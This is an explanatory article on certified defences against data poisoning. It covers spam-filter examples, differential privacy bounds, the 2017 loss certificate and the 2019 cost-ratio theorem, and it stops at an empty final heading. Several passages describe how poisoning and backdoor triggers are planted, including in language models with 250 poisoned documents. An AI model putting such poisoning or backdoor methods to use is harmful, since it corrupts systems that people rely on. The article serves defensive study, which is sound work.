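# Certified defences against data poisoning and their cost-based guarantees

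## Data poisoning, randomised training and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or deletes training items so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. A certified defence is a way of training a model, or of drawing predictions from it, that comes with a mathematical proof limiting the effect of an attack. The proof guarantees that the effect stays within a stated limit as long as the attacker changes, adds or deletes no more than a stated number of training items. Many of these proofs rely on randomness in training and on differential privacy,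 which computer scientists first developed to protect personal records.

### A poisoned spam filter

Suppose a mail service retrains its filter every week on 10,000 messages that users have marked, half of them as spam and half as legitimate. The filter scores each word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. (The popular filter SpamBayes starts from this formula and then smooths the result.) If "refinance" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones, its score is 0.8, which counts against any message containing it. A spammer then opens a few accounts, sends them 30 offers containing the word and reports every one as "not spam". These false reports make up only 0.3% of the data, but the word now occurs in 40 of 5,030 legitimate messages and still in 40 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score drops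 to 0.50, and the filter treats it as neutral.

Spammers try to poison the training data of real filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups reporting huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

One kind of attack, called an availability or untargeted attack, lowers the model's accuracy across the board. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues filled emails with an entire dictionary and had SpamBayes train on them, correctly labelled as spam. Ordinary words then got high spam scores. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The attack emails were very long, and 204 of them contained more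 than six times as many words as the rest of the training set. Damage this broad shows up in the usual accuracy figures.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who sends spam full of words likely to appear in a rival's bid, so that the bid will be filtered as spam. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

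A backdoor attack ties the bad behaviour to a trigger. The spammer puts an odd string of characters into a batch of messages, reports them all as legitimate, and later adds the same string to any message meant to get through. The filter works as before on mail without the string, so tests on ordinary mail don't reveal the backdoor. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that large neural networks suit this attack partly because they have enough capacity to memorise a few poisoned items without getting noticeably worse at anything else.

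The share of training data that an attacker corrupts is a poor measure of a backdoor attack on a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with more clean text for the larger models, and tried to plant a trigger that would make them produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Certificates accordingly define the attack size, k, as the number of training items (or, in some settings, participating users) that the attacker may change.

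### What the attacker knows and what counts as a change

A proof needs a threat model, an exact account of what the attacker knows and can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, set out one that suits randomised training. Their attacker knows the whole clean training set, the learning algorithm and the probability distribution of its random noise. Only the noise actually drawn during training is hidden. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k items in whatever way does most harm. They also defined the attacker's goal as minimising a cost, and proved a lower bound on its expected value.

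The guarantee deliberately allows for an attacker who can read the training data. Few spammers have that access to a mail service, but a bound that holds against those who do also holds against everyone else. However, the proof requires the noise to stay secret. If the attacker knows the draws, training becomes a deterministic function of the data, and the attacker can look for a single item that changes the result. Some certificates don't require secret noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every set of parameters that training could reach from the permitted datasets, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's starting values.

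"May change k items" is still ambiguous, so two certificates for "k = 10" can describe attackers of quite different strength. The spammer can insert items by filing new reports, delete them by getting reports withdrawn, or replace them by taking over old accounts and reversing their verdicts, which leaves the total the same. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which certifies single predictions by training separate models on disjoint parts of the data and taking a vote, counts insertions and deletions. Altering an item, even just flipping its label, counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a certificate for nine changes covers only four altered messages. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows only replacement in the training data, but its attacker may also disturb the test input. It sets separate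 limits on the number of corrupted items and on how far each may move.

The unit a certificate counts matters as much as the operation it covers. A spammer who files a thousand reports from each of three accounts has changed 3,000 items but corrupted only three users.

### From tested defences to certificates

Most defences against poisoning come with no proof that they work. A common one, data sanitisation, removes training items that look abnormal. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that such filters stopped many attacks in the literature. They then designed three new attacks to get past the filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%. Tests against only the older attacks would have made the filters look sound.

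Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers still almost never test against an attacker who knows the defence. When they re-ran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, report a similar problem in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without handing over their data. Newer adaptive attacks have overcome several defences there that were supported only by experiments.

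More testing cannot cover every possible attack. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to flip exactly five labels among 10,000 reports, even without changing the text of any message. An experiment tries only a handful of these poisoned datasets, chosen by the experimenter, while the attacker can use any of them.

A certificate guarantees that some property holds for every dataset D′ that an attacker can produce by making at most k changes to the clean data D. In a certified prediction, the property is that the output on a given test input stays the same. In other certificates, it is a limit on how far an average can move. The guarantee holds however the attacker found D′, so a better search or a new attack cannot break it within the limit of k changes.

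An attack can still break the assumptions behind a certificate. A certificate for five changes to the training data doesn't cover six. Nor does it show that the model's answer was right, since a filter that passes every message gives the same answer whatever the training data. And a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Sosnin and colleagues call a method sound if it declares a property true only when it is true. Most certification methods are sound but miss some true cases, so the certified radius, the largest attack size for which the proof holds, is a lower bound on what the model can withstand.

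The defender normally has only the data as they arrived, which may already be poisoned, and never sees the clean dataset D. But if the attacker made at most k changes, D is within k changes of the data the defender has. If the filter's prediction is certified for every dataset within that distance, it is the same prediction the filter would have made without the attack. The changes are reversed from the defender's side, however, so getting back to D would mean deleting whatever the attacker inserted.

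### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

With a deterministic learner, changing one report may alter the trained filter, with no general limit on how much. Randomising the learner gives a smoother measure of the effect. A randomised mechanism, M, takes a dataset and returns a random output, so each dataset has a probability distribution over outputs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) lists as examples adding Gaussian noise to an input, noisy training, which yields a distribution over models, and random subsampling, which yields a distribution over datasets. Poisoning shifts the output distribution, and the task is to determine how far k changes to the dataset can shift it.

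Differential privacy answers this for one change. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, wrote the standard textbook on it. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one item and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The limit works in both directions because the two datasets can swap places. Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a filter that lets a certain fraudulent message through, and δ = 0.00001. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so after one changed report that chance is at most 1.105 × 1% plus 0.001%, or about 1.11%. At ε = 8, the factor is roughly 2,981, and the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing. The δ term allows for outcomes that were impossible before the change, since a multiplying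 factor alone would keep their probability at zero. A mechanism satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, and work in 2026 got tighter bounds by using the full curve of these pairs, called the privacy profile.

Differential privacy was originally designed to protect confidentiality. If one person's record barely affects the output, the output reveals little about that person. The inequality that bounds this effect also limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning one record.

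Like attack size, "differ by one item" needs a precise definition. Ma and colleagues use the phrase without saying whether one dataset has an extra item or one item has been replaced. Sosnin and colleagues mean that one item replaces another. Xie and colleagues also use a user-level version, in which the datasets differ by everything one user contributed.

Differential privacy survives post-processing, meaning that anything computed from the output of M, without going back to the data, is differentially private with the same ε and δ. This holds because the definition already covers every set of models. If f is a function of the trained model, then "f(M(D)) is in S" is the same event as "M(D) is in the set of models that f maps into S". The guarantee for a randomly trained filter therefore also covers each of its verdicts and any score that an attacker might compute from them.

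For k changes, one can walk from D to D′ through intermediate datasets, one change at a time, and apply the inequality at each step. Two steps give a factor of e^(2ε) and an added term of δ + e^ε·δ, because the second δ passes through the first multiplication. After k steps the added terms form a geometric series, and the result is group privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

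If ε and δ refer to adding or deleting one item, a replaced item counts as two steps. The price of each further change compounds, as the fraudulent message shows, again with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a 1% chance on clean data:

| Changed reports (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Added term | Upper limit on the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.00001 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.00016 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 0.00061 | 7.4% |
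| 30 | 20.1 | 0.0018 | 20.3% |
| 40 | 54.6 | 0.0051 | 55.1% |

At 46 changes the limit passes 100%, although applying the inequality to the opposite outcome still guarantees about a 1% chance that the filter catches the message. Group privacy therefore gives a strong guarantee against a few changed items but a weak one against attacks of the sizes seen in experiments. Holding the factor at 2.72 would require an ε of about 0.01 per email against the 101 dictionary emails, and 0.004 per document against 250 poisoned documents.

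The bound can sometimes be improved for a particular mechanism. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves stronger guarantees by treating each combination of additions and deletions separately instead of grouping all changes together.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of training items and computes a gradient for each, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that item. Ordinary training averages these gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly, so one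 unusual item with a very large gradient can greatly change the model. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a threshold S to length S while keeping their direction. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ times S, and averages the result before taking the step.

If S = 1 and σ = 1, a poisoned report whose gradient has length 50 contributes a vector of length 1 after clipping, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Inserting the report moves the sum by at most 1, and replacing another report with it moves the sum by at most 2, which is another reason to specify which operation a guarantee covers. Xie and colleagues apply the same method to users instead of items in federated learning. The server clips each user's whole update before adding noise, so a user with a thousand false reports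 contributes no more to a round than the threshold allows.

A poisoned item has little influence in a single training step, but it can return in later batches. Privacy accounting adds up its possible influence over the whole run, allowing for the fact that random batches often leave it out, and gives the ε and δ for the finished model. More noise makes both smaller, but it also makes it harder for the filter to learn from honest reports. Clipping shortens the gradients of honest reports as well as poisoned ones. NIST lists differential privacy among the defences against targeted poisoning, but warns that models trained this way may be less accurate than standard ones.

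## 2017: the first certificates bound the loss a poisoner can cause

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage poisoning can do to an ordinary classifier trained on a real dataset. Theorists had already designed classifiers that provably tolerate corrupted data, but only under strong assumptions about how the data are distributed, according to Koh and colleagues. The 2017 method instead calculates the limit from how the clean items in the dataset are arranged and which poisoned items a filter would let through. It adds no random noise to training.

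### Poisoning as a game

The defender begins with n clean items, and the attacker adds k poisoned ones. A filter then discards anything that looks abnormal, and the defender picks the model parameters, θ, that give the lowest total loss on the remaining items. The attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training procedure, and wants the trained model to have a high average loss on fresh test data.

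Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters. One discards items too far from the average of their class, such as the average spam message. The other, called the slab filter, measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

Finding the best attack exactly is intractable, because the effect of any set of poisoned items depends on the model the defender would train on it. The 2017 method replaces test loss with something easier to handle, in three steps. First, if the dataset is large, the average test loss should be close to the average loss on the clean training items. Second, adding the losses on the poisoned items to the total and still dividing by n cannot lower that average, because losses are never negative. Third, if the filter removes few clean items that matter, the result is roughly the quantity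 the defender minimises in training. Poisoning then becomes a minimax problem, because the attacker tries to maximise the same quantity. Its value, M, is the highest training loss the attacker can force on a defender who always responds with the best θ.

Any choice of θ gives an upper bound on M:

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean items) + (k/n) × (highest loss of θ on any item the filter permits).

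The worst the attacker can do to this θ is insert k copies of the item on which it has the highest loss. The defender's trained model has the lowest training loss of any available model, so its loss cannot exceed that of θ on the same data. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, duality makes the bound tight, meaning that the lowest value of U(θ) equals M, provided the attacker may give poisoned items fractional weights.

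Suppose the mail service uses the hinge loss, has 10,000 clean reports and expects at most 300 false ones. If some θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean reports and a loss of 2.5 on the worst message the filter permits, then U(θ) = 0.05 + 0.03 × 2.5 = 0.125. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified message, so an average loss of 0.125 means an error rate of at most 12.5%. If a laxer filter allows a message with a loss of 20, the same θ gives U(θ) = 0.05 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.65, which is nearly useless as a guarantee.

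### An attack from the same calculation

The algorithm searches for a θ with a low U(θ) over k rounds. In each round it finds the permitted item with the highest loss under the current θ, records U(θ), and adds the item to a list. It then adjusts θ to reduce the average clean loss plus k/n times the loss on that item. The lowest recorded U(θ) is the certificate. The k listed items form a candidate attack, and training on them and the clean data shows how much loss they actually cause.

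The true value of M lies between these two numbers. Let f_t(θ) be the average clean loss plus k/n times the loss on the item chosen in round t. At the current θ, f_t equals U(θ), because the algorithm chose the worst permitted item. For any fixed θ, the average of f_t over all k rounds equals the total loss on the clean data and the whole candidate attack, divided by n. The gap between the certificate and the loss the attack causes is therefore at most the average regret, which is how much higher the average loss per round was with the changing θs than with the best fixed θ. Standard gradient methods for convex losses make the average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√k.

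In the published reviews of *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, one referee at first doubted the lower end of this range because the algorithm may stop before θ converges. But any k permitted items are a possible attack, so the loss they cause cannot exceed the worst case. The referee accepted this after the authors replied.

The two numbers are lower and upper bounds on the training loss, which includes the loss on the poisoned items. An attack can raise this loss by adding items that the model fails to fit, while the model still predicts well on honest mail. Koh and colleagues met this problem when they tested a slightly improved version of the 2017 attack on the Enron spam data. Against a filter that discards items with high training loss, the attack raised the error only to 10.0%. They then required every poisoned item to have a low loss under a chosen set of bad parameters,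 so that fitting these items would pull the model towards those parameters. This raised the error to 23.7%.

### When the ceiling fails

Training loss can stand in for test loss only if there is enough data and the model doesn't overfit. A model that memorises its training set can have a low training loss and still do badly on new messages, whatever the certificate guarantees. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, is the usual remedy for overfitting, but it can help the attacker. When Koh and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their Enron experiments, test error under attack generally rose for models defended by the filter based on distance from the class average. The stronger penalty made it harder for the model to fit the clean and poisoned items at once.

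The same step also requires the test data to resemble the clean training data. A spammer may want only one fraudulent message delivered, and that message can get through every time even if the average error is at most 12.5%. The certificate therefore covers untargeted attacks but not targeted or backdoor ones.

The other main assumption is that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. If the filter discards most of the legitimate mail in a minority language because it lies far from the average legitimate message, the model may do badly on such mail. The certified bound will not account for these errors, because it is calculated as if the discarded messages had little effect.

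An attacker can also target the filter itself. If the defender computes the class averages from data that include the poison, the attacker can shift them until the slab filter lets harmful items through. Koh and colleagues report that the 2017 work used this approach to raise the error on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, by 39 percentage points with 30% poisoned data. Their own gradient-based search raised it by only 7.5 points with the same share of poison, so someone relying on that search would have badly underestimated the danger.

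Computing U(θ) also requires the clean items, which a defender already under attack cannot separate from the rest. The method is therefore most useful for comparing filters at the design stage, on data the defender trusts. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which is realistic for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. Bounds on what poisoning can do to a whole neural network that don't rely on random noise came years later.

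### Which datasets resist

Koh and colleagues report that, with both filters in place and class averages that the attacker could not influence, no attack using up to 3% poisoned data could significantly raise the test error on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. The protection was weaker for Dogfish. The IMDB dataset, whose film reviews a classifier has to sort into positive and negative, was much more vulnerable, and 3% poisoned data raised its test error from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% with the same share of poisoned data and a stronger attack, so the 2017 figure was a lower limit on the possible damage.

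An attacker who controls 3% of the data can cause an 11-point rise because practical learners minimise a convex substitute for the number of misclassified items, such as the hinge loss. The substitute has no upper limit, so a few extreme items can outweigh many ordinary ones. Koh and colleagues calculate that if a defender could minimise the number of misclassified items directly, the same attacker could add only about 3.1 points of error on the training set, but that minimisation is computationally hard.

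Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied why some datasets are much more vulnerable to poisoning than others. They proved that linear classifiers can resist poisoning if the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisoned items is small. When they tested the best known attacks with 3% poison and no filter, the error rose by less than 4 points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. Low error on clean data did not guarantee safety. Enron was still highly vulnerable after they removed the 3% of messages nearest the boundary between the classes. A filter helps by shrinking the set of permitted items, but it doesn't change how far apart the classes are.

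Each result applies only to a particular combination of dataset, filter and classifier. The referee who had queried the proof warned against judging a dataset safe or vulnerable from how one linear model fared under attack. Another referee thought readers might read too much into the word "certificate", which has a strict meaning in complexity theory.

### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

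In October 2017, Jeff Wu suggested a way to obtain guarantees without relying on the shape of the data. In a short note, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, he pointed out that user-level differential privacy also limits poisoning by an attacker who controls one account. If the outcome the attacker wants would otherwise have probability p, the attacker can raise it to at most e^ε p + δ.

Wu's example was a Netflix dataset of about 100 million ratings from 500,000 users on 20,000 films, an average of only 5,000 ratings per film. If 1% of the users were malicious, those 5,000 users could give an average film as many ratings as it had from honest users, and they could hide by rating other films plausibly. Wu doubted that any method could tell such a campaign from normal behaviour. Differential privacy would help against a simpler attack, in which a single user gives bad ratings to every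 film but one, because a user-level guarantee covers all of that user's ratings at once.

He acknowledged that assuming a weak attacker to get a guarantee goes against good security practice. But he argued that existing systems probably had no guarantees at all, and that creating accounts often takes money or effort. If so, the money or effort an attacker needs rises in proportion to the number of accounts, k, and the question is whether the damage rises faster.

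When δ is zero, group privacy limits the damage to roughly linear growth with the attacker's spending only while kε is small. At ε = 0.1, five accounts give a factor of 1.65, close to the 1.5 of linear growth, but fifty give 148, where linear growth would give 6. When ε is zero, k accounts can add at most kδ to the probability, so the bound grows only in proportion to the attacker's spending, which Wu called exactly what a defender would want.

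He then raised objections to his own proposal. The attacker chooses k, so the defender cannot assume that kε is small. With his Netflix figures, keeping the factor for 5,000 malicious users down to 2 would require an ε of about 0.00014 per user. He also objected that useful algorithms with ε equal to zero are hard to find, and that the guarantee for large groups gets even worse when both ε and δ are above zero.

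Wu thought a closer analysis of a particular algorithm might give a better limit for groups than applying the one-user inequality repeatedly. Alternatively, the guarantee could cover only groups below a certain share of all users, and other methods, such as watching for unusual patterns of account creation, could catch larger groups. He did not know how good a guarantee either approach could give.

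Jagielski and Oprea later argued, in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, that differential privacy is not itself the defence and that robust learning algorithms explain much of its success against poisoning. Their argument concerns why privately trained models resist poisoning in practice, and the mathematical limit holds even if they are right.

Economists and computer scientists who study strategic behaviour had used much the same limit for years. McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that it leaves participants little to gain by lying, whatever outcomes they prefer. Aaron Roth's lecture notes, *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), derive the result for expected values. Multiplying the inequality for each outcome's probability by the participant's utility from that outcome, then summing over outcomes,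 shows that expected utility changes by at most the same factor of e^ε. This holds for any non-negative utility, but it covers only one person changing their own report.

Steinhardt and colleagues could handle hundreds of poisoned items, but only for convex losses, an attacker who wants a high average loss, and data that meet their assumptions. Wu's argument did not depend on those conditions, but it bounded only the probability of an outcome and did not give a general measure of an attacker's success. Ma and colleagues filled these gaps in 2019 with a bound that holds for k changes to any training set, for any differentially private learner, and for any attacker's goal that can be expressed as a cost.

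## 2019: the attacker's goal as a cost, and a lower bound on its expected value

One spammer may want a single fraudulent message delivered, while another wants so much legitimate mail blocked that users switch the filter off. Ma and colleagues put all such goals in the same form. The attacker chooses a function, C, that gives every possible trained model a number, which is low for models that suit the attacker. Earlier researchers had also treated poisoning as a minimisation problem, but for learners that always turn a given dataset into the same model. A private learner, M, can turn one dataset into many different models, so the attacker has to minimise an average:

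J(D′) = E[C(M(D′))].

E averages over the random noise in training, and J(D) is the same average for the clean data. If M is differentially private, an attacker who makes k changes cannot reduce J(D′) below a limit that Ma and colleagues calculated from J(D), k and the privacy parameters.

### Three goals written as costs

In a parameter-targeting attack, the attacker wants training to produce a particular model, θ*. The cost is half the squared distance between the trained model θ and θ*, C(θ) = ½‖θ − θ*‖². A spammer might take the current filter, set the weight of "refinance" to zero and use the result as θ*.

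In a label-targeting attack, the attacker lists some inputs with a desired label for each, and C(θ) is the average loss of θ on that list. The spammer could list ten fraudulent messages and label each one "legitimate". These messages don't have to appear in the training data.

In a label-aversion attack, the list has the true labels and the attacker wants the model to get them wrong. C(θ) is then the negative of the average loss on the list, so a lower cost is still better for the attacker.

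An attacker can't push a parameter-targeting or label-targeting cost below zero, because distances and losses are never negative. A label-aversion cost is never positive, and it has no lowest value if the loss has no upper limit. A lower bound on J(D′) helps the defender in every case, because the attacker wants J(D′) to be low. For label aversion, it amounts to an upper bound on the expected loss, a quantity close to the one Steinhardt and colleagues bounded in 2017.

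C can also be a yes-or-no score. If C is 1 when the filter blocks a particular message and 0 when it lets the message through, J is the probability that the filter blocks the message.

### The cost ratio and its proof

For a learner that is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and for every dataset D′ within k changes of D, the theorem states that

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) if C is never negative, and

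J(D′) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D) if C is never positive.

The proof starts with a single changed item and a cost that is never negative. Pick any threshold a ≥ 0 and consider the set of all models that cost the attacker more than a. Differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so it covers this one:

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a].

The next step turns these probabilities into averages. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of its tail probabilities:

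J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da.

For example, suppose the cost is 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average is 0.9. The chance that the cost exceeds a threshold a is 0.5 for a from 0 up to 1, and 0.2 for a from 1 up to 3. The area under the graph of this chance against a is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, the same as the average.

The inequality holds at every threshold, so it also holds for the areas: J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′), or equivalently J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D).

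For a cost that is never positive, the proof uses the models that cost less than a, for thresholds a ≤ 0. The average is now minus the area under the curve:

J(D′) = −∫₋∞^0 Pr[C(M(D′)) < a] da.

Differential privacy also holds with D and D′ swapped, so Pr[C(M(D′)) < a] is at most e^ε · Pr[C(M(D)) < a], and the area for D′ is at most e^ε times the area for D. J is minus this area, so J(D′) ≥ e^ε · J(D). Because J(D) is negative or zero, multiplying it by e^ε can only lower the bound or leave it at zero. A lower bound allows the attacker to reduce J(D′) further.

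As in group privacy, each of the k changes contributes one factor of e^(−ε) or e^ε, which gives the theorem.

The mail service trains its filter once a week, so each week it gets one random draw rather than an average. The tail inequality also applies to a single draw, because it holds at each threshold separately. If 1% of training runs on clean data would produce a filter that gives the attacker a cost below a given threshold, then after k changes to the data at most e^(kε) × 1% of runs would.

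Parts of this argument were older. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) had already extended the one-change ratio for utilities to k colluding players, who can gain at most a factor of e^(kε). It also proved the converse. If the ratio holds for every non-negative function of the output, the algorithm must be ε-differentially private, because the function can be 1 on any chosen set of outputs and 0 elsewhere. A learner that isn't ε-differentially private therefore can't resist every attack goal this well, though it may resist some.

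In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used the same integral to defend against attackers who alter the input to a finished model. They treated the pixels of one image as the records in a database, and they proved the version with δ above zero. Their defence needs a randomised classifier that processes each image many times with fresh noise. Ma and colleagues needed randomness only in training, so their finished filter can classify the same message the same way every time.

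The theorem does not cover costs that can take either sign, as Roth warned in a footnote. Suppose the cost is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so J(D) = 0. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities can shift to 0.48 and 0.52 respectively, which makes J(D′) = −0.04. No multiple of J(D) equals this, because every multiple of zero is zero. Splitting such a cost into its positive and negative parts and applying the matching half of the theorem to each still gives a guarantee.

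### How many changes an attack needs

The theorem also gives the smallest attack that could reach a given target. Suppose the attacker wants to divide a non-negative cost by τ. The limit e^(−kε) · J(D) has to fall to J(D)/τ or lower, which requires

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ,

rounded up to a whole number. The same count applies to an attacker who wants to multiply a non-positive cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, halving a cost takes at least 7 changes, because ln 2 is 0.693. Cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24, and to a hundredth at least 47. At ε = 1, the same reductions might need only 1, 3 and 5 changes. Where an altered item counts as two changes, 4 altered items might be enough to halve the cost at ε = 0.1.

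This count doesn't depend on J(D), so a defender can compute it without having seen the clean data. It is a lower bound, though, and there may be no attack that succeeds with 7 changes.

The 2017 certificate gives much tighter bounds where its assumptions hold. For a filter with an expected loss of 0.05 on honest mail, the cost ratio at ε = 0.1 limits the loss to 0.136 after 10 changes, 1.0 after 30 and about 5 × 10^11 after 300. The 2017 formula for U(θ), with a loss of 2.5 on the worst message that gets past the sanitisation filter, gives 0.0525 for 10 poisoned messages and 0.125 for 300. The cost-ratio bound grows exponentially with k rather than linearly, but it needs none of the 2017 assumptions.

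### Learners with δ above zero

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and its guarantee comes with a δ above zero. The tail inequality then becomes

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a] + δ.

Integrating this over all thresholds from zero to infinity adds an infinite amount, so the bound is empty. Ma and colleagues therefore assumed that the size of the cost never exceeds some number C̄. The thresholds then run only from 0 to C̄, the extra term comes to C̄δ, and for one change

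J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(D) − C̄δ).

The bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose that training on clean data has one chance in 100,000 of producing a model with a cost of 1,000,000, and otherwise produces one with a cost of zero. J(D) is then 10. With δ = 0.00001, the definition of differential privacy allows a single changed item to remove the rare outcome and reduce J from 10 to zero. If the cost is never positive, a single change may instead create a rare outcome with a very large negative cost, and J can fall by any amount.

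None of the three costs has a built-in limit. Models can lie arbitrarily far from θ*, and the usual loss for logistic regression grows without limit as a model becomes more confidently wrong. A defender can sometimes impose a limit by restricting which models the learner can choose. In one of the 2019 experiments, parameter vectors had length at most 2 and each item's features had length at most 1, so predictions lay between −2 and 2. For an attacker who wanted a prediction of 1, half the squared error was therefore at most 4.5.

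Truncation also works for costs that are never negative. A lower bound on the expected value of the truncated cost, the smaller of C and C̄, is also a lower bound on the expected value of C, because C is never less than the truncated cost. Truncation fails for costs that are never positive, because it raises the cost of the outcomes the attacker wants most.

To get from one change to k, let J_i be the expected cost after i changes, so that

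J_i ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_(i−1) − C̄δ).

A constant makes this recursion easy to solve. Let s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1) and add s to both sides. Since C̄δ = (e^ε − 1)s, the right-hand side simplifies, leaving

J_i + s ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_(i−1) + s).

Each change now multiplies the shifted cost by e^(−ε) at worst. After k changes,

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s,

or zero if that is larger. The role of δ is to lower the limit by s · (1 − e^(−kε)), which is never more than s. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a largest cost of 1, s is about 0.000095. The table shows the limits for J(D) = 0.5.

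| Changes (k) | Lower limit on J(D′), δ = 0 | Lower limit on J(D′), δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45242 | 0.45241 |
| 7 | 0.24829 | 0.24824 |
| 20 | 0.06767 | 0.06759 |
| 50 | 0.00337 | 0.00327 |
| 80 | 0.00017 | 0.00007 |
| 86 | 0.00009 | 0 |

The limit reaches zero at 86 changes. The minimum number of changes needed to divide the cost by τ becomes

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[τ(J(D) + s)/(J(D) + τs)],

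and for very large τ this approaches (1/ε) · ln(J(D)/s + 1), which is 85.7 in the example. Ma and colleagues drew attention to the contrast with δ = 0, where no finite number of changes can bring a positive expected cost to exactly zero. In practice the contrast matters little at these settings. By 80 changes the guarantee without δ is already down to 0.00017, and few defenders would care about the difference between that and nothing.

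### A sign error in the printed proof

For costs between −C̄ and 0, one change gives

J_i ≥ e^ε · J_(i−1) − C̄δ.

Subtracting s from both sides and again writing C̄δ as (e^ε − 1)s gives

J_i − s ≥ e^ε · (J_(i−1) − s),

and after k changes

J(D′) ≥ e^(kε) · (J(D) − s) + s,

or −C̄ if that is larger. This agrees with the theorem as Ma and colleagues stated it. In the longer version of the paper, however, the proof by Ma and colleagues has e^(−ε) in place of e^ε at the subtraction step, and carries the wrong exponent through to its last line. The shorter conference version by Ma and colleagues leaves out the proof and has the right exponent in the theorem.

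The misprinted formula cannot be right, because an attacker may choose to change nothing, so that D′ = D. With δ = 0, the formula would then require J(D) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D), which is false for every negative J(D). The mistake affects only those lines, since the step before them is correct and directly implies the stated theorem.

With the correct exponent, the guarantee for a non-positive cost can become trivial after relatively few changes. Suppose the expected loss on honest mail is 0.05 and the loss cannot exceed 1, so that J(D) = −0.05 and the lowest possible cost is −1. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the lower bound reaches −1 after 30 changes. This number depends on where the clean cost lies in its range, and therefore on how the defender scales or shifts the cost.

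### Attacks on private learners

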